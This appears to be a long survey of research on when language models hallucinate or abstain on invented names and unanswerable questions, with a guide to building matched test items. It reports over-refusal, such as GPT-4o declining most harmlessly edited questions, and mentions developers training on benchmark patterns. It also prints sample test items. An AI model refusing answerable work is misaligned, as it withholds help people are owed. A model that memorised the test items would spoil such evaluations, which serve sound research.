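Jung and Gonen ran the full benchmark on six small open models and asked four kinds of question about every name. The table gives the average hallucination rate for each kind and the rates for the best and worst models. The averages for dates and places are calculated from their results for each model.

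| Question | Six models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16.2% | 10.0% | 46.5% |
| When did it originate or happen? | 22.0% | 1.4% | 76.7% |
| Where did it originate or happen? | 28.7% | 4.0% | 83.5% |
| What does it mean? | 33.4% | 13.8% | 86.7% |

Every row used the same names, none of which referred to anything. The models were twice as likely to err when asked what a name meant as when asked whether the thing existed, so the form of the question has a large effect of its own.

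One explanation Jung and Gonen give is that a question about meaning presupposes that the thing exists. This can't be the full explanation, because a question about dates presupposes it too, and Llama was much less likely to invent a date than to affirm that a fictitious thing was real. They also suggest that some questions constrain the answer more tightly. Many different sentences could pass for a definition, but a date has to be specific.

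The names may also contain some evidence about their meanings. Anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin can make a sensible guess at what "levamisole dermatitis" means, but the name doesn't help them guess when the condition was discovered. Questions about dates are therefore a better choice than questions about meanings for a tester who wants the evidence to be missing.

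More capable models show the same pattern. On a subset of technical terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash went wrong on 6.3% of questions about whether a term exists and 41.6% of questions about what a term means. So the model can often tell that a term is not real when asked directly, but it still defines many such terms when asked only for their meaning. The test did not include Google's current Gemini 4 models.

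Across the 23 models, neither larger size nor specialist training consistently lowered hallucination rates. In the Qwen 3 family, rates generally fell as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, but rose again at 32 billion. For questions about where fictitious events took place, for example, the rate rose from 16% to 43%. Medical training roughly halved the rate on invented medical terms in one pair of models, from 90% to 47%, but raised it in another, from 67% to 76%. A model with legal training had a rate of 90% on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it came from.

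### Good scores and general caution

Of the six models, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average hallucination rate, 7.3%, followed by Qwen 2.5 7B with 9.1%. Gemma 3 12B had the highest, 73.3%. Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts, each appearing at least 500 times in Dolma, to find out whether the models with low rates were declining every question.

Most models abstained much more on the invented names than on the common concepts, so they were not abstaining at a constant rate. But Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 8B, which had the best scores on invented names, also tended to abstain more on real concepts. Jung and Gonen accept that a general tendency to abstain may explain part of these three models' success.

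A model may be right to decline when asked when or where a common scientific term originated, because many such terms have no recorded date or place of origin. These refusals should not all be counted as false abstentions. Questions about terms with no recorded origin combine a familiar name with missing evidence, as a positive control requires, but they are unlabeled and mixed with questions that do have answers. Separating the two kinds by hand would make the comparison much more informative.

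### Do plausible names get more invented answers?

If models react to odd names, they should abstain more on the oddest ones. To test this, Jung and Gonen asked seven open models four kinds of question about each invented name and counted how many of the 28 replies were hallucinations. They then correlated that count with several features of the name.

| Feature of the name | Correlation with hallucination |
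|---|---|
| How probable a language model finds it | 0.19 |
| How surprising its least expected join between words is | −0.20 |
| How similar it is to the real name it came from | 0.21 |

All seven models invented answers more often when the names were plausible. But the effect is weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). How plausible a name looks is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will invent an answer.

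This result may understate the effect of oddness, because Jung and Gonen designed all their invented names to look plausible. A test with names ranging from ordinary phrases to strings of random letters might show a stronger correlation.

However, wariness of odd names may not explain all of the correlation. A model may also mistake an invented name for a real one that it resembles. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", for example, a model might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. Odd names lead to this mistake less often, so they would produce fewer hallucinations even in a model that is not suspicious of them.

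### Are invented names a stand-in for rare real ones?

Developers usually care more about rare diseases and obscure court cases than about things that don't exist. But questions about rare things are slow to write and check, so Jung and Gonen argue that invented names can serve as a proxy for rare ones.

The main evidence is that abstention on invented names correlated more strongly with abstention on rare real concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, than with abstention on common ones (0.777 against 0.306). The models also declined in similar ways for invented names and rare concepts. For a typical model, about 9% of the refusals on invented names would have had to change type (from admitting ignorance to asking for context, for example) to match the mix for rare concepts, compared with 43% to match the mix for common ones.

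Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *HalluHard*. Their main benchmark has 950 questions on law, medicine, research and coding, each with follow-up questions in the same conversation. The best system they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still made unsupported claims about 30% of the time. Such high rates left them unsure whether models were fabricating freely or struggling with obscure facts, so they ran a side experiment with 350 short questions.

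For artworks and research papers, the experiment compared 50 questions about fabricated works with 50 about niche ones, meaning art by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Both sets used the same templates, such as one asking who wrote a given paper. Models abstained more on the fabricated works and gave more wrong answers about the niche ones.

Fan and colleagues suggest that a niche work leaves traces in the training data that are too thin to support a correct answer but enough to make a guess worthwhile, whereas a fabricated work leaves none. This is plausible, but the wording of the titles may also have contributed to the difference. The fabricated artwork title "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", for example, sounds more like a fantasy novel than the real title "Surface 6" does. The questions may also have been less closely matched than they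 intended, since their published examples ask about an artwork's dimensions and its gallery, and neither question is among the art templates they list.

### How both results can be true

A correlation shows whether two rates rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Every model could abstain much more often on invented names than on rare ones, and the two rates could still correlate perfectly across models.

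The 0.777 correlation also covers 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of names. Each model appears eight times, so differences in general caution between models can produce a high correlation.

| Model and question | Abstains on invented names | Abstains on rare real things |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model, dates | 80% | 75% |
| Cautious model, meanings | 90% | 65% |
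| Bold model, dates | 20% | 25% |
| Bold model, meanings | 30% | 15% |

The correlation over the four rows is 0.93. Yet within each model, switching from dates to meanings raises abstention on invented names and lowers it on rare things. The average abstention rates also differ, at 55% for invented names and 45% for rare things, in the same direction that Fan and colleagues found.

General caution probably does not explain most of the real correlation, though. Abstention on common concepts is a rough measure of a model's tendency to decline everything, and a partial correlation shows what remains after allowing for it:

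(0.777 − 0.306r) ÷ √[(1 − 0.306²)(1 − r²)]

Here r is the correlation between abstention on rare and on common concepts. The result is at least 0.75 for any value of r. The measure is imperfect because most models seldom decline common concepts, which leaves little variation. Still, the figures give no sign that a habit of declining everything produces the result.

A model that declines anything unfamiliar would produce a high correlation regardless of whether it has the fact, because rare and invented names are both unfamiliar. A model that tracks its own knowledge well would also produce a high correlation, because it would lack the answer in most cases of both kinds, so the correlation cannot distinguish between the two models.

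Invented names are therefore a reasonable way to predict which models will abstain most on rare things. But they give a poor estimate of how often a model will make something up about a rare disease, and if Fan and colleagues are right, that estimate will be too low. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, so the size of the error is hard to guess.

### Real things that are too new to know

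*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses questions about real additions to the video game *Minecraft* that appeared after a cut-off date, rather than questions about invented names. One question is how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor. The answer is 4, but the game's wiki had no page about the item until July 2025.

This design reveals a weakness of invented names. A model that says brastovexin does not exist is right, even if it had no good grounds for being so sure, but the same reply about copper horse armor is false. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it separately from admitting ignorance. For example, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points.

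When the 27 models had no documents to consult, they denied the premise in 32.4% of their replies to the unanswerable questions and correctly admitted ignorance in only 17.1%. An invented-name test that accepts both replies would therefore give them a score almost three times as high as one that accepts only admissions of ignorance. Denial may have been so common partly because the instructions did not warn the models that the game might contain newer items. The results also come from a single video game, which is a narrow basis for a general rate.

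Giving the models five passages from the older wiki raised the rate of proper abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. Gemma 4 31B's rate rose from 6% to 83%. The passages did not contain the answer either, so this increase is not evidence-sensitivity. A passage that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armor may make the absence of copper easier to detect, or the format may encourage the model to check whether the text contains the answer. Either way, a model's abstention rate in a closed-book test may be a poor predictor of its rate with supplied text.

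### Does reasoning training reduce abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%. This is surprising because reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which might be expected to help them notice when information is missing.

The researchers assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, only a few of which involve invented names. For three of the datasets, they copied mathematics and science questions that began with some background and deleted the background from the copies. They tested 20 models, but the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models.

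| Original model | Abstention on unanswerable questions | After reasoning training | Abstention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | −20 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | s1.1 32B | 43% | −28 points |

The 24% is therefore an average loss of 24 percentage points. Relative to the original rates, the losses are larger, about 30% and 39%.

Several details limit how far the figure generalizes. Kirichenko and colleagues ended s1.1's reasoning by adding the words "Final Answer:", which invite an answer and might account for some of the drop. Their judge, a small Llama model, matched human labels 88% of the time, but that check used only replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. They also measured abstention at successive stages of another model's training. The stage that rewarded correct answers to checkable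 problems lowered abstention by only two points in the smaller version and one point in the larger.

The chains of reasoning suggest that the models sometimes detected that information was missing. One question, with its background deleted, was how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall. In its reasoning, s1.1 noted that the ladder's length was missing, tried several lengths, and then gave 6√2 metres per second as its final answer. A tester who saw only that answer would assume that the model had overlooked the omission.

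Later results are mixed:

- **OpenAI's o1.** Kirichenko and colleagues varied how hard this model reasoned. On the science questions it abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, while on two sets of mathematics questions the rate hardly changed.
- **GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek.** In the side experiment by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without it, especially on niche works. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.
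- **GPT-OSS 20B.** Jung and Gonen found that when they asked where invented terms came from, this model's hallucination rate fell from 73% at low reasoning effort to 44% at medium. But at medium effort it finished only 25% of its replies within the length limit, and the 44% covers only those. The unfinished replies may have been the ones in which it was struggling most.
- **Thirteen models with a reasoning switch.** Thakur and colleagues found that without documents, turning reasoning on lowered proper abstention by 14 points on average. With documents, the effect varied. It rose from 35% to 63% for Qwen3 8B but fell from 36% to 16% for Qwen3.5 27B.
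- **Medicine and robotics.** *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain on medical questions. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests questions about a robot's surroundings, found marginal gains for the smallest models and declines for larger ones.

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers define abstention differently. When models in the tests by Thakur and colleagues reasoned without documents, they often denied that the item existed instead of admitting they didn't know. Most tests with invented names would count these denials as abstentions, which would change Thakur and colleagues' finding about reasoning.

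Training also affects abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention after such training in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so reasoning need not make abstention worse. The 24-point figure is good evidence about two models from early 2025, but not about current ones.

### The missing cells

None of these studies fills all four cells of the two-by-two design with matched items.

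| Study | Evidence present, familiar name | Evidence present, invented name | Evidence missing, familiar name | Evidence missing, invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and Gonen | Common concepts | Missing | Missing, apart from some unmarked questions about common concepts | Invented names |
| Fan and colleagues, side experiment | Missing | Missing, though niche works come close when the model knows the answer | Missing | Fabricated works |
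| Thakur and colleagues | Older game features | Missing | Missing | New features, which are real but unfamiliar |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Original mathematics and science questions | No matched items | The same questions without their background | No matched items |

Kirichenko and colleagues do have one dataset about fictional species, which provides enough data to answer some of its questions but not others. But these questions have no counterparts among the mathematics and science pairs, so comparing the two sets would not separate the effect of the invented names from that of the subject.

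Those pairs come closest to a positive control, because the final question keeps the same familiar words whether or not the background is there. The deletion is far from subtle, however. One of the resulting questions reads, in full apart from its four options, "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" A model could decline this because it sounds like a fragment, without considering what evidence it would need. (In fact, s1.1 picked an option.)

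The first three studies don't include the exposure control, which uses an invented name but supplies the answer. It would be easy to add. PhantomBench would need one more sentence per name, such as one giving a date for the "Delta Air train crash" before asking when it happened. Llama 3.1 8B almost never invents a date for a fictitious thing (1.4%). If it also refused to repeat a date it had just read, that low rate would be a sign that it was reacting to the name rather than to the lack of evidence.

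## Writing matched answerable and unanswerable items

One short passage can fill all four cells of the two-by-two design. The tester writes it with the answer included, makes a second version without the answer, and then copies both versions with the name changed.

### From one passage to four items

Like the number of boxes in the clinic's cabinet, the answer should be something that the model can't have learned in training or work out from the name. For a question about a dose, the time at which an imaginary patient took it is therefore a better choice than its size:

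*Mr Hale came to the ward with a sore knee. A nurse gave him one dose of paracetamol. She noted that he took it at 2.40 pm.*

*At what time did Mr Hale take his dose of paracetamol?*

The tester then replaces the deciding sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length. "She noted that he took it at 2.40 pm" becomes "She noted that his daughter rang at 2.40 pm". The new sentence still contains a time of day, so a model can't identify the unanswerable item by noticing that a number is missing. The tester keeps the sentence about the nurse because, without it, nothing in the passage would show that Mr Hale had a dose at all, which the question assumes.

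Swapping paracetamol for brastovexin, in both the passage and the question, completes the set.

| Item | Passage | Question | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: evidence present, familiar name | Mr Hale came to the ward with a sore knee. A nurse gave him one dose of paracetamol. She noted that he took it at 2.40 pm. | At what time did Mr Hale take his dose of paracetamol? | 2.40 pm |
| *b*: evidence present, invented name | Mr Hale came to the ward with a sore knee. A nurse gave him one dose of brastovexin. She noted that he took it at 2.40 pm. | At what time did Mr Hale take his dose of brastovexin? | 2.40 pm |
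| *c*: evidence missing, familiar name | Mr Hale came to the ward with a sore knee. A nurse gave him one dose of paracetamol. She noted that his daughter rang at 2.40 pm. | At what time did Mr Hale take his dose of paracetamol? | Abstain |
| *d*: evidence missing, invented name | Mr Hale came to the ward with a sore knee. A nurse gave him one dose of brastovexin. She noted that his daughter rang at 2.40 pm. | At what time did Mr Hale take his dose of brastovexin? | Abstain |

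A model may reply "2.40 pm" to *c* and *d* because it is the only time in the passage. This is still a failure to abstain, but the filler sentence has made it more likely. If this happens often, the tester can try a filler with no time in it, though the missing number then becomes a cue that the question is unanswerable.

The filler works like a placebo, since it keeps the form of the deciding sentence but drops the content. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, used the same idea to test whether small code-writing models benefit from seeing details of their own errors. On 40 hard tasks, the models produced a program that passed the visible tests for 10 tasks when the prompt contained real error patterns, and for 12 when it had the same layout without the useful content. The experiment is too small to show that the two prompts are equally good, but it provides no evidence that the error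 details helped.

One set is weak evidence, because Brastovexin might resemble something in the model's training data or Mr Hale's passage might be confusing. Each name should therefore appear in several passages and each passage with several names. The position of the deciding sentence should also vary, since it comes last here and a model could learn to rely on that.

### Making sure the answer has gone

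Supposedly unanswerable items often have an answer. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, turned answerable questions into unanswerable ones by replacing a word with its opposite, or one name with another of the same type from the same passage. Human judges could answer 22% of the altered questions. They could also answer 17% of a sample of questions that paid writers had made up for SQuAD 2.0, a widely used reading test, and intended to be unanswerable.

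In one failure, the passage said whom Chopin's father married. The program changed "Chopin's father married who?" to "Chopin's mother married who?", which the same sentence answers. If such errors make a fifth of the items in cell *c* answerable, a perfect model will abstain on only 80% of them, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it answers questions it should not.

*Load-Bearing Context* has a mechanical way to find sentences worth removing. For each example *j* in a linguistic puzzle, it calculates

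D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example *j*

In a puzzle about the Pali language, one example contains the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need that word, so D = 2. Of 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one such example. But when Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared each damaged puzzle with the answer key, it classified 13 of the 46 as still solvable. A solver can sometimes rebuild a missing word from parts that occur elsewhere, so counting identifies good candidates for removal but doesn't prove that the puzzle is unanswerable without them.

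People should then try to answer every item from the passage alone, without knowing which version they have. For a large set, models can do the first round of checking, as long as no model checks items it wrote. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) had four models write items and check one another's. On the harder of its two collections, Amazon's Nova Pro approved 98.5% of the items it had written, while the other models approved 55.5% of them.

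### What to match, and how to measure it

When the tester compares *a* with *c*, or *b* with *d*, the name stays the same, so only the deciding sentence and its filler need to match. Comparing *a* with *b*, or *c* with *d*, takes more care because the two names may differ in several ways.

| Feature | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Run both names, and both sentences, through the tokenizer of each model in the test |
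| Word frequency | Count occurrences in a large collection of text; for an invented name, count its parts |
| Surprise | Average the improbability of the tokens, using a language model |
| Plausibility | Ask people whether the name looks like an error (1) or a well-formed name (5) |
| Specificity | Ask people whether it sounds like an everyday phrase (1) or the name of a particular thing (5) |
| Question type | Ask for the same kind of fact in the same words |

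For a name of n tokens, the surprise in bits is

−(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) ÷ n

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token after reading the text before it, and so on. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/64 give (1 + 3 + 6) ÷ 3, or about 3.3 bits. The same calculation helps in choosing between fillers. Gautam and colleagues generated several versions of a question and kept the one that a language model found least surprising, so they preferred "When did Beyonce start becoming unpopular?" to "When did Beyonce end becoming popular?"

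The two rating scales come from Jung and Gonen, whose instructions give "Ppvyi" as an example of a 1 for plausibility and "Purple Gravity Vegetable" as a 5. For specificity, "Purple Vegetable" is a 1 and "Gravitational Violet Flora" is a 5. If there are too many names for people to rate, a model can rate them instead. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used a model to score 3,000 invented names on five such scales. The rating model had no web access and did not see the tested models' replies.

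Matching the number of tokens is the easiest step, and some researchers match nothing else. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) matched its fabricated names only on token length, and acknowledges that the models might still have reacted to unusual letter patterns or rare parts of names. A tester can change people's names one part at a time. Wang and Song paired each famous person with one control who shared the first name and another who shared the surname, which helps show which part a model is responding to.

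Some features can't match because the comparison depends on their difference. For example, paracetamol is a common name and brastovexin has a frequency of zero. The tester has to decide in advance what "odd" means. If the claim is about unfamiliar names, the two names should differ in frequency and be as similar as possible in everything else. If it is about strange spelling, a better comparison is between two unfamiliar names, one spelled strangely and one made of ordinary words.

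Answerable and unanswerable items need to ask exactly the same type of question. *Relational Linearity* compared requests for different kinds of facts about invented subjects. Hallucination rates correlated with roughly how well a single linear rule inside the model links subjects to answers for each kind of fact. The correlation was still about 0.68 after the researchers controlled for the length of the names and prompts. A test that asked when patients took paracetamol but asked who prescribed brastovexin could therefore find a difference that had nothing to do with the drug names.

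### Inventing the name

A small program can learn which letters tend to follow one another in real words and then generate new words. *DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, gets its made-up words this way. It fixes some of the endings, so that a noun looks like a noun, and discards real English words, repeated letters and unpronounceable runs of consonants. To make up drug names, the program would be trained on real ones. The tester should avoid endings that reveal the drug's class to the model, such as "-olol" for beta blockers.

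Tighidet and colleagues gave their generator a useful list of prohibitions for names that have to fit a particular document: no ordinary first names or surnames, small edits of famous names, jokes, nonsense strings, or anything that contradicts the rest of the document. Names from novels or games are also a poor choice because models have probably read about them. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a separate category for this reason.

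Any of these methods can produce a real name by accident, so the tester should search for each name in quotation marks and try variant spellings. Drug names should also be checked against foreign registers of brand names. *Epistemic Familiarity* excluded invented words that exist in any natural language, since the models know many languages. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* ran a web search for each name in three of its four subject areas and kept a log of the replacements, which lets other researchers check the work.

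Its researchers argue that a control name matching that of an obscure real person does little harm, because the model probably wouldn't know that person either. This is reasonable, and a match hardly matters in Mr Hale's passage, since knowing about the drug would not reveal when he took it. A match with something well known does matter, because the name is then familiar to the model. Wang and Song screened names by popularity, rejecting any that belonged to a person with ten or more linked pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites.

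### Other ways to remove the evidence

Replacing one sentence is slow work, and benchmark builders have mostly used quicker methods. Each tends to leave a cue of its own.

| Method | Example | Cue it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Cut the sentence about 2.40 pm | A shorter passage or an abrupt join |
| Replacing the whole passage | Supply a passage about Renaissance art | A change of subject |
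| Contradiction | Give 2.40 pm in one sentence and 4.10 pm in another | Two competing answers |
| False premise | Ask about a second dose when he had only one | A sentence that denies the premise |
| Missing condition in mathematics | Give a distance but no speed | A vague phrase where a number belongs |

**Deleting** essential information is close to the ideal, and deleting something inessential makes a good control. *Load-Bearing Context* removed either the most important example from each puzzle or one chosen at random, and told the models to reply "N/A" to any question they could not answer. Across the 106 damaged puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, and Gemini 3 Flash did so twice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 21 puzzles, 11 after a targeted deletion and 10 after a random one. Random deletions sometimes remove something essential too, so they should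 cause some abstentions, but Claude's abstentions hardly depended on whether the missing example mattered.

**Replacing the passage** with an irrelevant one can raise abstention far more than removing it. Wen and colleagues found this in 2024 with GPT-4o and, to a greater degree, with Flan-T5, a small Google model. Both models are now obsolete. On one set of biomedical questions, Flan-T5 never abstained when the passage was missing but abstained on 91.5% of the answerable questions when the passage was irrelevant. Adding an irrelevant passage to the right one, which leaves the evidence in place, changed GPT-4o's abstention rate by less than seven points on every dataset.

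*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) made the replacement less obvious by swapping the correct paragraph for the most similar one in the same article that annotators had not marked as the answer. The subject stays the same, but the unmarked paragraph may still contain the answer.

**Contradiction** adds conflicting evidence instead of removing evidence. For example, a passage might give two times for the dose. A model could learn to detect such conflicts without learning to detect missing evidence. If the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the result also depends on how well the passage is written. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models still relied on what they had learned in training. Xie and colleagues later attributed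 this to the crudeness of the swaps, since models readily accepted a contradictory passage that was coherent and convincing.

A false premise in the question has a similar drawback, because the passage supports a definite reply. If the passage says Mr Hale had only one dose and the question asks about his second, "He didn't have a second" is as much a correct answer as an abstention.

**Math problems with a missing condition** come closest to cell *c*, because the wording stays familiar but the solver lacks information it needs. In an example from *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), a contest awards 5 points for a correct answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one, while the altered version says only that each correct answer "adds points". The vagueness is a cue that the problem is unanswerable, since few real problems would leave out the number. *Load-Bearing Context* describes a cleaner approach,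 Ouyang's TreeCut, which builds each problem from a known chain of sums, so removing one link is certain to make it unsolvable.

A tester can remove the phrase that limits an ordinary question to a single answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* removes a year or an edition number and leaves every other word unchanged, though this makes the question ambiguous rather than removing the evidence needed to answer it.

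*RealFin* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, found that models also often fill in the missing condition with a default assumption, such as yearly interest when a question about a loan doesn't specify the period. If the assumption matches the original problem, the model reaches the original answer and is scored as correct under the old answer key. A tester should therefore delete the original answers from the key for every item in cells *c* and *d*.

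### What RefusalBench found

The most systematic collection of such edits is RefusalBench. Muhamed and colleagues compiled 176 ways to alter a question or its passage, which they divide into six types and three strengths. The model should still answer after a low-strength edit, such as one that removes a car's colour when the question is about its top speed. It should refuse after a medium- or high-strength edit. For example, "Answer Clause Excised" removes the one clause that contains the answer, while "Price Redacted" replaces a price with "an undisclosed sum", which makes the omission explicit.

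They applied the edits to 100 questions that came with one passage and 100 that came with ten. All the leading models had answered the single-passage questions correctly before the edits, so the original questions were not too hard. An item entered the collection only if all four checking models approved it. A human expert then approved 93.1% of a sample of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the ten-passage items.

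The models had to either answer or give a code for why they were refusing. The table shows how they replied, on average, to items they should have refused.

| Type of edit | One passage: answered anyway | One passage: refused with the right reason | Ten passages: answered anyway | Ten passages: refused with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 32% | 38% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 83% | 44% | 42% |
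| Missing information | 12% | 88% | 57% | 29% |
| False premise | 4% | 53% | 12% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 8% | 53% | 3% |
| Opinion or prediction | 10% | 50% | 33% | 26% |

The headline scores count only refusals that give the right reason, so they understate how often models abstain. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one passage, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with ten, at 47.4%. With one passage, models declined 94% of the questions that asked for the wrong level of detail, such as a national average when the passage gave two salaries. They nearly always gave missing information as the reason, which is a minor mistake.

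With one passage, models refused an average of 34% of the items with harmless edits. GPT-4o refused more than 60%, even though it had answered all the original questions correctly. The list of refusal codes in the prompt may have encouraged these refusals. A tester who used only damaged items would not have found this problem and would have rated GPT-4o highly, since it missed just 4.3% of them.

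With ten passages, models abstained on 46% of the harmless items and on 43% of those with missing information. The comparison is rough because the harmless items include all six types, but it shows no sign that abstention depended on the evidence. Faulty items can't explain much of this result, because the human expert passed 87% of the missing-information items in this collection.

Models that wrongly refused more often also wrongly answered less often (correlation −0.78 with one passage), as expected if they differed mainly in general caution. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved its refusals by less than one point. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. RefusalBench also has no matched invented names, so it can separate the effect of a harmful edit from that of a harmless one but can't measure the effect of an odd name.

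### Closed-book items

A closed-book item doesn't need a strange name if it asks about something real whose answer never existed or never reached the model.

| Kind of item | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Famous name, unrecorded fact | How many people crossed Tower Bridge on a given day in 1974? | Search for the answer itself, in archives as well as on the web |
| Famous name, impossible date | Which city was Erfurt twinned with from 1957 to 1962? | Find a fact that rules an answer out |
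| Rare real thing | The founding year of a small village football club | Confirm the fact, then test whether the model has it |
| Thing newer than the model | An item added to a game last month | Compare its date with the end of the model's training |

Tan and colleagues pair their Erfurt question with an answerable version that differs only in its dates, 1971 to 1976. Erfurt's first twinning was in 1971, so the question about earlier years has no answer. A model that knows this can correctly reply that there was no such city, so the tester should keep these items separate from questions whose answers nobody recorded.

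A database can't always supply such a proof. Some of Tan and colleagues' questions ask for a person who appears on two lists in Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as the editors of one work and the cast of another. If no name is on both lists, there may be no such person, or Wikidata may be missing an entry.

A failed search is the best evidence that a fact is unrecorded. The tester should record the search terms. Having a second person search independently takes little effort and will catch some mistakes. The answerable items should be as trivial as the unanswerable ones and, where possible, ask about the same names.

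Several multiple-choice questions can show whether the model has learned the answer for a rare real thing. With four options per question, as in Tan and colleagues' version, independent guesses will be right three times in a row only about once in 64 attempts. Things for which the model fails this check belong in the missing-evidence group, and the few for which it passes can serve as answerable items with unfamiliar names.

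New things are real and verifiable, but many developers do not publish when a model's training ended. Thakur and colleagues therefore used GPT-OSS 120B, whose stated cut-off is earlier than all of their new *Minecraft* pages, as a reference. Any correct answers it gave had to be guesses based on older features of the game. No model with an undisclosed cut-off did better, so they found no evidence that the new pages had leaked into those models' training data. The check is sensible, though a weak model could have seen the pages and still scored below a strong one that was guessing.

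### When the model answers from memory

Removing a fact from a passage doesn't make a question unanswerable if the model already knows the fact. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters answered 39.7% of the questions in SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, without seeing any passage. A version trained on text with the names removed answered 1.9%. Wen and colleagues checked a sample of biomedical questions that GPT-3.5 had answered without a passage and found that about 90% of the answers were correct.

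As with GPT-5.6 Luna's answers about celebrities, a tester shouldn't count such replies as failures to notice a gap.

The same problem may explain some strange results in *Load-Bearing Context*. Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after an example it had labeled essential was removed. The puzzles come from a published competition, so the model may have seen the solutions. It may also have inferred the missing rule, or the increase may be due to chance.

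The simplest check is to ask each question without its passage, as *LastingBench* (2025) does. If the model gives the right answer, the item is unsuitable for that model. Yes/no questions need several attempts, because a guess is right half the time.

Another check is to mask the names and see whether the model does worse. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) did this with news claims to test whether a model's verdicts relied on the claims' content or on memorized outcomes. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.032, because opposite changes on true and false claims nearly cancelled out. Masking also makes any claim harder to judge, so the researchers repeated the test on a model trained before the events. Since that model couldn't have memorized the outcomes, any drop in its performance had to come from the lost information.

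### Keeping the items fresh

Once a tester publishes a set of items, the next generation of models may train on it. Muhamed and colleagues analyse the effect on a fixed benchmark. In simplified form,

error in the score ≤ sampling error + drift

where drift is the largest gap that has opened up between what the old items measure and what the tester wants to know. Adding more items of the same age reduces the sampling error but leaves the drift alone. Only new items help with that.

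For the four-item sets, a practical routine would be:

1. Write several dozen passages with gaps for the patient, the drug and the time, along with a deciding sentence and a filler for each. Keep them private.
2. Before each test, generate new drug names and draw new times at random, then search for the names.
3. Build all four versions from the same draw, so that they stay matched.
4. Let models other than the writer check every item, and have people check a sample.
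5. Save the settings of the random generator, so that others can rebuild the exact test later.

Running the test on a commercial model sends the items to its developer, so even a private set does not stay entirely private. Muhamed and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could train on the patterns behind the edits without seeing a particular item. A model trained on thousands of passages in which a patient's daughter phones at the wrong moment may learn to abstain whenever a daughter appears. Test writers therefore need to replace the fillers and passages from time to time, as well as the names. They can judge how urgent this is by running some old sets alongside the new ones, since a model that does much better on the old sets has probably learned them.

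## Checking the items for give-away cues

Even carefully matched items can contain a pattern that their writer didn't notice. For example, the fillers might mention relatives more often than the deciding sentences do, or be a word longer on average. Testers can search for such patterns with a partial-input baseline. This is a simple classifier that receives only part of each item, such as the question without its passage, or only measured features such as length and word frequency. Testers train it on items labelled answerable or unanswerable, then use it to predict the labels of new ones. If it does much better than chance without the evidence, the items contain a give-away cue.

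An ordinary invented-name benchmark is likely to fail this check, because the names alone may distinguish the two kinds of item. In the four-item sets about Mr Hale, each name and each question appears equally often with and without the evidence, so neither predicts the label, but the passages still need checking.

### Guessing from the question alone

Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, used three datasets to train BERT, a language model that is tiny by today's standards, to guess from a question alone whether the accompanying text answered it. Natural Questions, drawn from Google searches, and TyDi QA, drawn from native speakers of 11 languages, contain questions from people who wanted to know the answer. In SQuAD 2.0, paid writers made up the unanswerable questions.

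| Dataset | Always giving the commoner label | Question only | Question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

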